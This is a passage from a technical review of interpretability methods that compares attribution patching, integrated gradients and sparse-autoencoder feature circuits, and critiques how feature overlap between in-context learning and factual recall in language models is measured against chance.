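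$$m(z'_j) = m(z_j) + (z'_j - z_j)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_j} + \tfrac{1}{2}(z'_j - z_j)^2\,\frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial z_j^2} + \dots$$

Subtracting $m(z_j)$ from both sides leaves the indirect effect on the left. Attribution patching keeps only the first term on the right:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_j = (z'_j - z_j)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_j}$$

The estimate is the change in the feature's strength times the gradient of $m$ at the clean value. The decoder adds the feature's direction $v_j$, scaled by $z_j$, to the activation $x$, so the gradient for the feature is the dot product of the gradient for the activation and that direction, $\partial m/\partial z_j = \nabla_x m \cdot v_j$. One backward pass gives $\nabla_x m$, and therefore the gradients for all the features. A pair of prompts needs two forward passes and one backward pass, no matter how large the dictionary is.

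In the toy example, $\nabla_x m$ is (0.1, 0.9). Ablating A changes its strength by −3, so the estimated effect on $m$ is −3 × 0.1 = −0.3. The estimate for B is −2 × 0.9 = −1.8.

The estimate is exact if $m$ is a straight-line function of $z_j$, and becomes less accurate the more $m$ curves. Marks and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects in Pythia-70M on 30 inputs. Attribution patching was generally accurate for SAE features, but underestimated effects in the first MLP and in the early layers of the residual stream.

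### Integrated gradients

Gradients at the clean prompt can be zero even when a feature matters. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives an extreme case. Some researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's output has moved from its clean output. At the clean prompt this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero, and attribution patching would score every component at zero.

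Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient over a series of points between the corrupted and clean values:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}^{\,\mathrm{IG}}_j = (z'_j - z_j)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{\,z' + \frac{k}{N}(z - z')}$$

Marks and colleagues used $N = 10$ points and found the estimates much more accurate in the early layers where attribution patching fell short. They blended the activations inside the model, which takes longer in deeper models. Hanna and colleagues used five points and blended the two prompts at the model's input, so everything inside the model changed together.

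A small example shows how much the choice of method matters. Suppose two features each go from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 1 on the clean prompt, and

$$m = \min(1,\ z_1 + z_2)$$

Either feature is enough to bring $m$ to its maximum of 1. Ablating $z_1$ alone leaves $m = \min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$, so the indirect effect of $z_1$ is zero, and the same is true of $z_2$. The gradient at the clean point is also zero, because the sum there is 2 and a small change can't bring it below 1. Yet ablating both features lowers $m$ from 1 to 0.

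For integrated gradients, let both features rise together from 0 to 1. While each is below 0.5, their sum is below 1 and each has a gradient of 1. Once they pass 0.5, both gradients are zero. The average is 0.5, so each feature gets half the credit, and the two halves add up to the full loss of 1. (With only five evenly spaced points that include the clean one, the estimate would be 0.4.)

This result holds only if the features move together. But Marks and colleagues write their formula for one component at a time, and if $z_1$ moves while $z_2$ stays at 1, the sum never falls below 1 and the score is zero again. Researchers who use integrated gradients should therefore report which features moved along the path.

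With a third feature that contributes 0.3 and has no backup, $m = \min(1, z_1 + z_2) + 0.3\,z_3$. If we keep every feature with an effect of at least 0.1, attribution patching selects only $z_3$, as does ablating the features one at a time. Integrated gradients selects all three features when they move together. If an in-context task relied on $z_1$ alone and factual recall used $z_1$ and $z_2$ as backups for each other, attribution patching would identify no shared features, while integrated gradients would identify $z_1$ as shared. Language models do contain backups. The copying heads that Feucht and colleagues studied could replace each other on lists of English words.

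### What to do with the reconstruction error

Some of the effect on $m$ may come from the SAE's reconstruction error, $\varepsilon$. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained, the error made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations. They include it in the calculation as a separate component. In the toy example, the error is (0.1, 0), so the estimated effect of removing it is −0.1 × 0.1 = −0.01.

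Marks and colleagues hold the SAE's error fixed when they calculate the features' gradients. If the software recomputed the error whenever a feature changed, the error and the SAE's copy of the activation would change by equal and opposite amounts. Their sum would stay the same, so every feature would get a gradient of zero.

When they removed the residual-stream errors from the model, its performance dropped severely. Removing the errors for attention and MLP outputs did less harm. A large error score in both tasks would weaken a claim that the tasks share nothing, but it would not show that they share anything, because the error is a whole vector and each task may use a different part of it.

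### From scores to circuits

Marks and colleagues use these scores to build what they call a *sparse feature circuit*. They apply SAEs to several parts of the model, score every feature and error, keep those whose effect exceeds a threshold, and then score the connections between them. They test a circuit by its *faithfulness*, which compares $m$ for the circuit alone with $m$ for the whole model and for a model with everything ablated:

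$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. When Pythia-70M chose between singular and plural verbs, circuits of fewer than 100 features and errors accounted for most of its performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. The measurement left the model's first two layers intact, because features there mostly respond to particular words and might not carry over to new sentences.

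### Task-detection and task-execution features

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to in-context learning in Gemma-1 2B, a model about 30 times as large as Pythia-70M. Its 23 tasks include antonyms, translation, verb forms, capitals of countries and picking the first item from a list. A prompt begins with an instruction such as "Follow the pattern:", followed by pairs of words joined by arrows, such as "hot → cold".

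Kharlapenko and colleagues started from function vectors, which can make a model perform a task without examples. They call these task vectors, and they computed each one by averaging the activations at the arrows over many prompts for the same task. When they encoded a vector with an SAE, more than ten features were active on average, most of them unrelated to the task, and the rebuilt vector worked less well than the original. They attribute this partly to the averaging, because the SAE had learned to encode only single activations.

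They therefore adjusted the features' strengths directly. If $\theta$ is the list of strengths, their cleaning procedure minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathrm{NLL}(\theta) + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_1$$

where NLL is the penalty for giving the right answers a low probability after the rebuilt vector is added to prompts without examples. In Gemma-1 2B, this removed about 70% of the active features while keeping or even improving the vector's effect.

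Some of the remaining features were what Kharlapenko and colleagues call *task-execution features*, which are most active just before the model has to complete the task. In the phrase "hot and cold", for example, the antonym feature is active on "and". Adding one of these features at layer 12 of the 18-layer model usually improved the model's predictions on one task or a few related ones. The tasks that involved translating into English shared a general translation feature.

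To find the rest of the mechanism, they turned to sparse feature circuits, with four changes:

1. They grouped tokens by their role in the prompt (instruction, input word, arrow, output word, line break or other) and added up each feature's effects within a group. A feature at the arrows and the same feature at the output words counted as two components.
2. They measured performance on every pair except the first, instead of only the last. When they used only the last pair, features that copy from earlier in the prompt hid the ones that perform the task.
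3. They ablated features by setting them to zero, whereas Marks and colleagues had used average values.
4. They searched only layers 10 to 17, because the estimated effects matched the exact ones poorly in the first layers and earlier features mostly represented individual words.

The circuits contained a second group, *task-detection features*, which are active when a pair has just been completed. In "hot → cold", the antonym detector is active on "cold". The following figures show how each group's total activation was spread over the prompt, averaged across tasks.

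| Token | Task-execution features | Task-detection features |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89.80% | 0.0% |
| Output word | 6.46% | 96.76% |
| Input word | 3.2% | 3.22% |
| Line break | 0.54% | 0.01% |
| Instruction | 0.00% | 0.0% |

Steering with detection features worked best at layer 11, one layer before the best layer for execution features. In the circuits, attention and MLPs connect the two groups, carrying information from completed pairs to the next arrow. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested this link by ablating the strongest detection feature for each task and measuring the activity of the execution features. The matching execution feature usually became much less active, but the link was unusually weak for naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form. They kept the attention weights fixed, so the test covers the information that attention carries between positions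 but not how the model determines those weights.

The circuits captured only part of the model's ability, with an average faithfulness of 0.6 on new prompts at 500 components. Several hundred features had to be removed to do comparable damage, while Marks and colleagues had needed to remove only a few. When Kharlapenko and colleagues limited the ablations to layers 11 and 12, they needed only about 10 to 60 components to reach a faithfulness of 0.6.

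They also tested whether each circuit was specific to its task by removing its most important components until faithfulness on that task fell to 0.3, then measuring the other 22 tasks. The removals mostly damaged only the original task, except for closely related pairs, such as the translation tasks, or naming the language of a person and of a place.

Their steering results are less clear-cut than this suggests. Before making the main comparison, they rescaled the effects for each task, set small effects to zero and left out features that had little effect on any task. When they subtracted features from prompts with examples instead of adding them to prompts without examples, the effects were much less specific, and features with no clear link to a task often substantially harmed performance on it.

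They also often found several competing features for the same task. They scored features by attribution patching, with the gradient taken at the clean prompt, so two competing features that can each perform the task alone may both get low scores, as in the $\min(1, z_1 + z_2)$ example. The circuits may therefore be missing some important features.

### What these features suggest about recall

Several of the 23 tasks combine in-context learning with factual recall. In a prompt that pairs France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo and then gives Peru, the examples show that the model should name a capital, but "Lima" must come from the weights. When the task is to pick the first item from a list, the answer is in the prompt. The difference between these two tasks is close to the difference between recall and in-context learning. However, Kharlapenko and colleagues did not build a circuit for recalling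 a capital without examples, so they could not test whether that circuit would use the same execution feature.

Factual recall might also depend on execution features. Researchers found these features by studying how the model uses examples, but they are also active in ordinary web text. One that helps the model predict cities and countries is most active in passages that name places, such as a sentence about someone coming from Oslo. In Geva's account of recall, the relation ("is owned by") reaches the end of the prompt and determines which attribute attention extracts. A feature for "a country comes next" could do the same whether the prompt states the relation in words or shows it through examples. The feature's activity in web text does not show that recall depends on it, but researchers could test this by ablating the feature on the Paris prompt.

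These results also help explain what Hoang and colleagues may have missed. Detection features are almost entirely inactive outside the output words, so a rule applied only to the final token of the prompt can't find them. Execution features are easier to find there, but the layer matters. Kharlapenko and colleagues also found execution features in Gemma-2-2B, the model Hoang and colleagues used. The best layer for its task vectors was 16, while Hoang and colleagues looked at layer 12.

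### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows the estimated effects between components, as well as their effects on the answer. Each component is a node, and a connection between two nodes is an edge. For an earlier feature $u$ and a later feature $d$, the estimated effect that passes through the edge is

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\cdot\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\cdot(u' - u)$$

Suppose $m$ rises by 0.5 for each unit of $d$, $d$ rises by 0.4 for each unit of $u$, and the corrupted prompt lowers $u$ by 3. The effect through this edge is then 0.5 × 0.4 × (−3) = −0.6.

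Hanna and colleagues built a graph of this kind for factual recall in GPT-2 Small, with attention heads and MLPs as the nodes. The model reads "Tirana, the capital of" and should continue with "Albania". The corrupted prompt replaces "Tirana" with "Brasilia", and $m$ is the logit of "Albania" minus the logit of "Brazil". The dataset has 190 such prompts. The graph has 32,491 edges, and they selected circuits of different sizes from it using attribution patching and integrated gradients. They replaced the activations on all other edges with those from the corrupted prompt and measured faithfulness.

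At every size, the circuit from integrated gradients was more faithful by at least 0.2. The prompts, the model and the measure were the same, so the difference comes from how the two methods score edges. Integrated gradients did not always estimate the exact effects with less error, but across the six tasks its scores correlated better with them, and generally agreed with them more often among the few dozen most important edges. For building a candidate set, ranking the important components correctly is more useful than a small average error. The recall circuit can't show whether recall and in-context learning share features, since its nodes are whole heads and MLPs.

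### Features near the selection cutoff

Graphs with SAE features as nodes have another weakness if the SAE uses some form of the TopK rule, as two of the three dictionaries in Hoang and colleagues' study do. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, examined what happens to features near the cutoff between those the SAE keeps and those it sets to zero.

For example, suppose an SAE keeps only the two highest-scoring features, and the encoder gives features A, B and C scores of 5.00, 1.02 and 1.00. The SAE keeps A and B. If ablating a feature in an earlier layer lowers B's score by 0.03, the SAE keeps A and C instead. B's strength falls from 1.02 to 0 and C's rises from 0 to 1.00, although no score moved by more than 0.03. A standard attribution graph includes only the features that were active before the ablation, so it predicts a slight drop in B and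 misses C.

Li measured how often this happens in five public pairs of TopK SAEs for small Pythia models, each pair covering two neighbouring layers. Ablating one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. When it did, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73–84% of the total squared change in feature strengths. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, which have no limit on the number of active features, such features accounted for only 5%.

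Li's alternative, the *margin graph*, adds the predicted change to every feature's score, then reapplies the TopK rule. On one Pythia-70M pair, this cut the median error in the predicted strengths from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1.

But better predictions of the features did not lead to better predictions of the model's output. Li put the predicted strengths back into Pythia-70M and measured the model's preference for the correct verb form. Over 4,893 ablations, the average error was 0.285 logits for the margin graph, 0.146 for the standard graph, and 0.237 for predicting no change. When one feature replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction of the activation can jump even though the activation has hardly moved. The reconstruction error normally changes in the opposite direction and cancels most of the jump, but Li's test kept the error fixed, so the switching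 features made the output predictions worse. Li tested only one task and one pair of SAEs this way, so it is unclear how general the result is.

A tiny difference in score can determine whether a feature enters a candidate set, which can distort a comparison of two capabilities. If features B and C have similar directions, the SAE may select B for one task and C for the other, and a count of shared features would miss what the tasks have in common. Li found a related problem in SAEs trained from different random starting points. Rewriting one SAE's graph in terms of all of another SAE's features recovered 85% of the graph, but using only the second SAE's active features recovered 47%. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss.

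### One method for both capabilities

None of these studies applies the same attribution method to both in-context learning and factual recall in a single feature dictionary. Hoang and colleagues examined both capabilities, but neither of their rules for selecting features is an attribution method. Kharlapenko and colleagues applied attribution to prompts with examples, and Hanna and colleagues applied it to recall without a dictionary. The tests by Marks and colleagues and by Li concern other behaviours, mainly grammar.

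The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run. The corrupted version of a Word Content prompt could swap the labels "find" and "our" in the examples, and the corrupted Paris prompt could change the city to Tokyo. The metric $m$ would be the logit of the right answer to the clean prompt minus the logit of the right answer to the corrupted one. Researchers would score features at every position, moving all their values together from corrupted to clean. They would also repeat the scoring with zero in place of the corrupted values, so that features equally strong in both prompts could be selected.

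The threshold should be a share of the total effect. If corrupting the prompt lowers $m$ by 10 in the recall task and by 2 in the in-context task, a fixed threshold of 0.1 is 1% of the effect for recall and 5% for in-context learning. The recall set will tend to be larger for that reason alone. All later computation depends on the residual stream at the chosen layer, so the integrated gradients scores for all its features and errors add up to approximately the total change in $m$, which makes the shares easy to calculate.

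Attribution can find shared features when they exist. Marks and colleagues built separate circuits for making a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause ("the athlete that the managers like") and across a prepositional phrase ("the secretaries near the cars"), and the two circuits shared over 85% of their features. Those tasks are much more alike than following a code and recalling a country, so the result supports the method but doesn't predict what the experiment would find.

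## Counting shared features and comparing the count with chance

The number of features that two candidate sets share depends heavily on how large the sets are, so researchers usually turn the count into a ratio. *Intersection over union* (IoU), also called Jaccard similarity, divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features in the two sets together. The *overlap coefficient* divides it by the size of the smaller set:

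$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad \mathrm{overlap}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)}$$

Suppose set A has 4 features, set B has 10, and 3 features are in both. There are 11 distinct features, so the IoU is 3/11, or 0.27, and the overlap coefficient is 3/4, or 0.75. The overlap coefficient reaches 1 whenever the smaller set lies inside the larger one, but the IoU reaches 1 only when the sets are identical. The IoU can't exceed the smaller set's size divided by the larger's, which is 4/10, or 0.40, here.

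It is best to report both IoU and the overlap coefficient. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) reports both for the parts of a small model that edit strings of symbols, calling the overlap coefficient "intersection over minimum". Some pairs of tasks have an IoU of about 0.4 but an overlap coefficient of about 0.6.

### Overlap between the in-context tasks

Hoang and colleagues report IoUs for their candidate sets. The highest IoU between two in-context tasks was 0.40 in the TopK dictionary, 0.36 in the Matryoshka dictionary and 0.13 in the ReLU dictionary. The number of shared features follows from the IoU and the sizes of the two sets. The TopK pair has sets of 5 and 9 features, so the number shared, $s$, satisfies $s/(14-s) = 0.40$, which gives $s = 4$. The last three columns below come from the same kind of calculation.

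| Dictionary | Tasks | Set sizes | IoU | Shared features | Highest possible IoU | Overlap coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Literal Sequence Copying, Word Content | 5, 9 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Matryoshka | Word Content, Token Translation | 14, 16 | 0.36 | 8 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Matryoshka | Word Content, PrOntoQA | 14, 20 | 0.31 | 8 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| ReLU | Word Content, PrOntoQA | 25, 78 | 0.13 | 12 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

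Hoang and colleagues conclude that the ReLU dictionary reuses features across tasks less than the other two, but the gap looks smaller when measured by the overlap coefficient. Nearly half of the ReLU features for Word Content are also in the PrOntoQA set, compared with 57% in the Matryoshka dictionary. The IoU of the two ReLU sets is low partly because the PrOntoQA set is three times as large as the Word Content set.

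In the Matryoshka results, some features also recur in more than two tasks. Word Content has 14 features and shares 8 with each of two other tasks, so at least 2 of the 14 must be in all three sets.

Hoang and colleagues interpret the overlaps as a small group of features that may support computations common to in-context learning. The overlaps are larger than random selection from the whole dictionary would produce. Random sets of 5 and 9 features out of 65,536 would share 0.0007 features on average, while the TopK sets share 4.

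But every feature in these sets is active on at least 90% of a task's prompts, and few features in a dictionary are active that often. If the Matryoshka dictionary had only 35 features that are active at the end of nearly any structured prompt, random sets of 14 and 20 drawn from them would share 14 × 20 / 35 = 8 features on average, the same number that Word Content and PrOntoQA share. Karvonen and colleagues list uninterpretable features that are active very often among the known problems with SAEs, so some of the shared features could be of this kind. Applying the 90% rule to ordinary text would show how many such features the dictionary has.

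Hoang and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation. Ablating a task's whole set of features lowered accuracy more than ablating equally active features did, so the sets contain more than features that are always on. Because they ablated whole sets, it is unclear whether removing the shared features or the task-specific ones caused the larger drop.

### No overlap with the city–country facts

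In each of the three dictionaries, none of the features selected for the four in-context tasks is in the RAVEL set for city–country facts, so all 12 comparisons show no shared features. Hoang and colleagues claim this only for the selected sets, not for the whole dictionary.

In these comparisons, the IoU would have been close to zero even with complete overlap. If all 78 ReLU features for PrOntoQA were among the 12,900 in the RAVEL set, the IoU would be 78/12,900, or 0.006, while the overlap coefficient would be 1. For Token Translation, with 27 features, the highest possible IoU is 0.002, which rounds to 0.00 at the two decimal places that Hoang and colleagues use for the in-context tasks. A chart of IoUs therefore can't show whether a set lies wholly inside or wholly outside the RAVEL set. However, Hoang and colleagues also state that the in-context and RAVEL sets share no features.

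Token Translation shares 8 features with Word Content in the Matryoshka dictionary and none with the RAVEL set in any dictionary. This result is the hardest to explain by whether the answer comes from the prompt or from the weights. If the features divided that way, Token Translation should share some with each side, because it needs both the examples and stored German words.

One possible reason is that knowing German words and knowing where cities are may depend on different features, even though both come from training. Another possible reason is that the 90% rule removes features for particular words, such as "Apfel", because each is active on only a few of the translation prompts, and keeps only features that are active for any word in the list. If so, the Token Translation set includes features for the in-context part of the task but not for recalling the German words, and its lack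 of overlap with RAVEL doesn't show whether that recall uses the same features as RAVEL.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Finding zero shared features is strong evidence of separation only if random sets of the same sizes would usually share some. Hoang and colleagues don't report this comparison, but it can be calculated from the set sizes in their paper. The figures below come from that calculation, not from their study's results.

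Let the dictionary have $N$ = 65,536 features, of which $K$ are in the RAVEL set, and draw an in-context set of $n$ features at random from the whole dictionary. The number of shared features follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement. Its average, and the probability of sharing none, are

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{shared}] = \frac{nK}{N}, \qquad P(0) = \prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{N-K-i}{N-i} \approx \left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)^{n}$$

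In a dictionary of 10 features with 4 in the RAVEL set, a random in-context set of 2 would share 0.8 features with it on average. The chance of sharing none would be 6/10 × 5/9, or one in three.

The table gives the average number of shared features, followed by the probability of sharing none. For PrOntoQA to share none with RAVEL in the ReLU dictionary, all 78 features drawn must fall outside the RAVEL set, and each has about an 80% chance of doing so.

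| In-context task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | 0.98; 0.33 | 0.22; 0.80 | 0.22; 0.79 |
| Word Content | 4.9; 0.004 | 0.39; 0.67 | 0.78; 0.45 |
| PrOntoQA | 15.4; 0.00000004 | 0.95; 0.38 | 1.1; 0.32 |
| Token Translation | 5.3; 0.003 | 0.60; 0.54 | 0.89; 0.40 |

In the TopK and Matryoshka dictionaries, random sets would often share no features either. Combining the four tasks doesn't change this much. Given the overlaps already described, the four TopK sets contain at most 46 distinct features and the four Matryoshka sets at most 38. The probability that a random set of that size would share no features with the RAVEL set is 0.13 for TopK and 0.11 for Matryoshka. Finding no shared features in these two dictionaries is therefore only weak evidence that in-context learning and factual recall use different features.

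In the ReLU dictionary, by contrast, random selection would give about 15 shared features for PrOntoQA, and the probability of getting none would be about 4 in 100 million. Something other than chance must explain why these two sets share no features. It could be a real difference between the capabilities or the way the researchers selected the features. Multiplying the four ReLU probabilities together would exaggerate the result, because the in-context sets share features with one another.

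### How the selection rules could keep the sets apart

The 90% rule selects features that are nearly always on, while the binary mask selects features whose strength varies from city to city.

Suppose a feature that passes the 90% rule is also active at the names of cities, with a strength of 3.0 at "Paris" and 3.1 at "Tokyo". Swapping it moves the activation by 0.1 along the feature's direction. Swapping a feature for France, with a strength of 4 at "Paris" and 0 at "Tokyo", moves the activation by 4. Even if both features matter equally to the model's answer, the training signal for including the France feature in the mask is 40 times as strong.

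Another obstacle is that the PrOntoQA features come from the colon at the end of the prompt, while the swap takes place at the city's name. A feature that is active on colons is probably off at both "Paris" and "Tokyo", so swapping it changes nothing. If its mask entry starts at zero, training leaves it there, and the feature can't be selected however much it matters elsewhere.

This explanation is inferred from how the rules work, and Hoang and colleagues did not test it. It is also incomplete, because the 90% rule requires a feature to be on but allows its strength to vary, so an in-context feature whose strength varied a lot between cities could enter the mask.

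Still, the ReLU result is easier to explain if most of the PrOntoQA features produce no change at all when swapped. The ReLU mask contains a fifth of the dictionary, including many features with little measurable effect, so even a weak or accidental influence on the answer seems to be enough for a feature to be included. If the PrOntoQA features were merely irrelevant to recalling countries, the mask should have included a few of them by accident, but it included none.

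Researchers could check this with the existing model and dictionaries by measuring how strongly the 78 PrOntoQA features activate at the names of many cities. If only 10 of them are ever active there, the sets could have shared at most 10 features.

They could also run the 90% rule on the city–country prompts and compare the features it selects with the RAVEL mask. Both sets come from factual recall, so if they share no features, the lack of overlap between RAVEL and the in-context tasks is not evidence that the capabilities differ. If they share many, the difference between the selection rules is a less likely explanation for that lack of overlap.

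Ma and colleagues ran a check of this general kind on candidate reasoning features. In one model and layer, they ranked features by three measures that compare a feature's activity on reasoning text with its activity on ordinary text. These included Cohen's $d$ and the ratio of how often the feature was active in each kind of text. They then calculated the Jaccard similarity between the top 100 features on each pair of rankings. The overlap was substantial for every pair, and their conclusions were the same whichever measure they used. Some agreement was likely because all three measures make the same basic comparison, whereas the 90% rule and the mask have much less in common.

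### A baseline that accounts for activity

The chance calculation wrongly assumes that every feature in the dictionary is equally likely to be in each set. A feature that is active on one prompt in a thousand can't pass the 90% rule, so the in-context sets come from a small and unusual part of the dictionary. The RAVEL set comes from a different part, which includes the many features mentioned earlier that rarely had a measurable effect.

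Correcting for this could raise or lower the expected overlap. Leaving out those features reduces the ReLU mask from 12,900 to 7,715. If the rest of the dictionary stayed the same, the expected overlap with PrOntoQA would fall from 15.4 to 9.2, and the probability of no overlap would rise to about 6 in 100,000. But the rest of the dictionary contains features that are rarely active on these prompts. If only 30,000 features were active often enough to count, the expected overlap would be 78 × 7,715 / 30,000, or about 20.

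A better baseline would compare each feature only with others that are about as active. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides a precedent in its test of whether a new kind of SAE learns different features from a standard one. It uses Jaccard similarity to compare the tokens on which two features are active, rather than to compare two sets of features. A feature from the new SAE counts as novel if its best match among the standard features has a similarity below 0.1.

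Rare features tend to look novel on this measure. Two unrelated features that are each active on 10 out of 10,000 tokens will probably share no tokens, for a similarity of 0. If each is active on 9,000 tokens instead, they will share about 8,100 of the 9,900 tokens on which at least one is active, for a similarity of 0.82. To account for this, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* replaces each feature's active tokens with an equal number of random ones, 20 times over, and recalculates the similarity. The random versions often fell below 0.1 as well, so part of the apparent novelty came from rarity. The real features still overlapped with the standard ones more than the random versions did.

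A baseline for the comparison with RAVEL could work as follows:

1. For every feature in the dictionary, record how often it is active and its average strength, both at the end of the in-context prompts and at the cities' names.
2. For each of the 78 PrOntoQA features, choose at random another feature with similar values.
3. Count how many of the 78 substitutes are in the RAVEL set.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and see how often the count is zero.

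This could change the conclusion. Suppose that features as active as the PrOntoQA ones enter the mask only 1% of the time, instead of the 19.7% average for the whole dictionary. The expected overlap would then be 0.78, and the probability of zero overlap would be $0.99^{78}$, or 0.46. That probability would be above 5% for any rate below about 3.8%.

Hoang and colleagues already have most of the data needed for this comparison. For their ablation experiments, they drew 20 random control sets for each in-context task, matched to the original set in size, frequency of activity and average strength. They could count how many of those control features are in the RAVEL set without running the model again. However, they matched the features at the end of the in-context prompts, so a control feature may still behave differently at a city's name. If the control sets also share nothing with the RAVEL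 set, the zero overlap is a property of features that are always on. If they share a dozen features with it while the real set still shares none, something about the in-context features keeps them out of the mask.

Researchers could directly test the explanation based on different rules by choosing substitutes that also roughly match the original feature in how much their strength varies between cities. If a count of zero were still unusual against that baseline, it couldn't be due to the swap missing features with constant strength.

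### When each rule finds only some of the features

Even without any conflict between the rules, two incomplete sets can easily miss what they have in common. If two capabilities truly share $S$ features, and the two rules independently find a fraction $p$ and a fraction $q$ of them, the expected number that appears in both sets is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{shared and found twice}] = S\,p\,q$$

Suppose the two capabilities share 100 features, and the rule used for each capability independently finds 10% of them. The expected number of shared features found by both rules is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, and the probability that no shared feature is found by both is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. Researchers would then wrongly report that the capabilities share no features more than a third of the time.

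How many shared features a count of zero rules out depends on how complete the candidate sets are. The largest number of shared features that would still produce a count of zero at least 5% of the time is 298 if each rule finds 10% of them, 31 if each finds 30%, and 10 if each finds half.

These feature sets are probably far from complete. The smallest in-context sets have 4 or 5 features, and if the tasks shared 100 features, a set of 5 could contain at most 5% of them. When Hoang and colleagues ablated the 5 ReLU features for Literal Sequence Copying, accuracy on prompts the model had answered correctly fell only to 95.7%, so most of what the model needs for copying must be in other features or at other positions. The TopK set for Word Content looks much more complete, since ablating its 9 features reduced accuracy to 18.4%. That drop shows that the set is necessary for the task, but the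 model may also use features outside it.

A similar doubt applies to the RAVEL mask. Karvonen and colleagues point out that changing a few important features can alter a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread across many. A mask that makes the model place Paris in Japan may therefore leave out features that also represent the country. They regard removing features as a stronger test, because it eliminates a concept's influence completely only if researchers have found all the features that represent it. The ReLU mask has 12,900 features, but its size alone doesn't show that it includes the right ones.

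The formula also assumes that the two rules select shared features independently. If shared features that pass the 90% rule are less likely than other shared features to enter the mask, the expected overlap is smaller than $Spq$. If one rule finds only features with constant strength and the other finds only features whose strength varies, the two sets never overlap, even if $S$ is large and each rule finds many of the shared features.

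### A fairer comparison

A fairer test would use one selection rule for both capabilities, such as the integrated-gradients scores described earlier, at the same position in the prompt. Mondorf and colleagues found that their masks selected noticeably different neurons for the same task depending on whether they replaced the excluded activations with zero or with an average. A study that used zeros for one capability and averages for the other could therefore find a difference caused only by that choice.

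The final token is the best position to compare first, because the model must produce its answer there in both tasks. A second comparison could use the position that holds the crucial information, such as the city's name in the factual recall prompt and the matching example in the in-context learning prompt.

Researchers should also select the same number of features for each task. Taking the $k$ highest-scoring features for each task allows the IoU to reach 1, and repeating this for several values of $k$ shows whether the result depends on the cutoff. A method's settings can greatly change the size of a set. When Mondorf and colleagues weakened the penalty on large masks, the share of the model's activations in the mask rose from 2.2% to 29.8% for copying a string and from 1.7% to 64.8% for repeating a string twice. Two random sets of those sizes would have an expected IoU of about 0.01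 with the strongest penalty and 0.26 with the weakest, so the same IoU could be well above chance at one setting and no better than chance at another.

The size of the sets also affects what a test can show. With the top 100 features for each task, random sets from the whole dictionary would share 0.15 features on average. The probability of sharing at least 2 is about 1%, so sets this small can be enough to detect sharing. But random sets would usually share none, so finding no overlap doesn't show that the tasks use separate features. Each set would need about 440 features for the probability of no overlap by chance to fall below 5%. If a matched baseline narrowed the comparison to 2,000 similarly active features, about 77 in each set would be enough.

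The comparison also needs a high-overlap baseline, such as the overlap between two feature sets selected for the same task from separate halves of its prompts. If those two sets share only 60% of their features, sets for two different tasks are unlikely to share more. Mondorf and colleagues recomputed one of their masks with five random seeds and got the same neurons each time, but a mask over 65,536 features in a different model may be less stable.

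It would also be useful to compare two kinds of factual recall, but Hoang and colleagues used only one factual task. The dataset that Huang and colleagues built could supply a second. It includes the countries of birth of 928 Nobel laureates, so the answers would again be countries but the prompts would be about people. If the tasks for cities and laureates also shared no features, a lack of overlap between cities and Word Content would not be evidence of a special divide between recall and in-context learning. The evidence for a divide would be stronger if the two factual tasks shared many features, the in-context tasks shared many features, and pairs with one task of each kind shared fewer than the matched baseline.

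Finally, a count treats a feature that carries 40% of an effect the same as one that carries 0.1%. If $a_j$ and $b_j$ are feature $j$'s shares of the total effect in the two tasks, counting only positive effects, then adding up the smaller of the two shares for every feature gives a weighted overlap between 0 and 1:

$$\sum_j \min(a_j, b_j)$$

Suppose two tasks have 100 features each and share only one, which accounts for 40% of the effect in one task and 30% in the other. The IoU is 1/199, or about 0.005, but the weighted overlap is 0.30.

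## How the choice of dictionary changes the overlap

A candidate set can only contain features that one SAE has learned. Another SAE trained on the same layer, with more features or from a different random start, may divide the same activations differently. The number of features that two capabilities share can therefore change even when the language model stays the same.

### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from earlier work. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, and a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

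In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a similar split in Gemma-2-2B, where one feature responds to tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another to tokens that start with a capital "L". To detect such splits, they trained a simple classifier on the single most useful feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. Adding the second feature raised accuracy sharply for "L" but not for "N", where one feature was enough.

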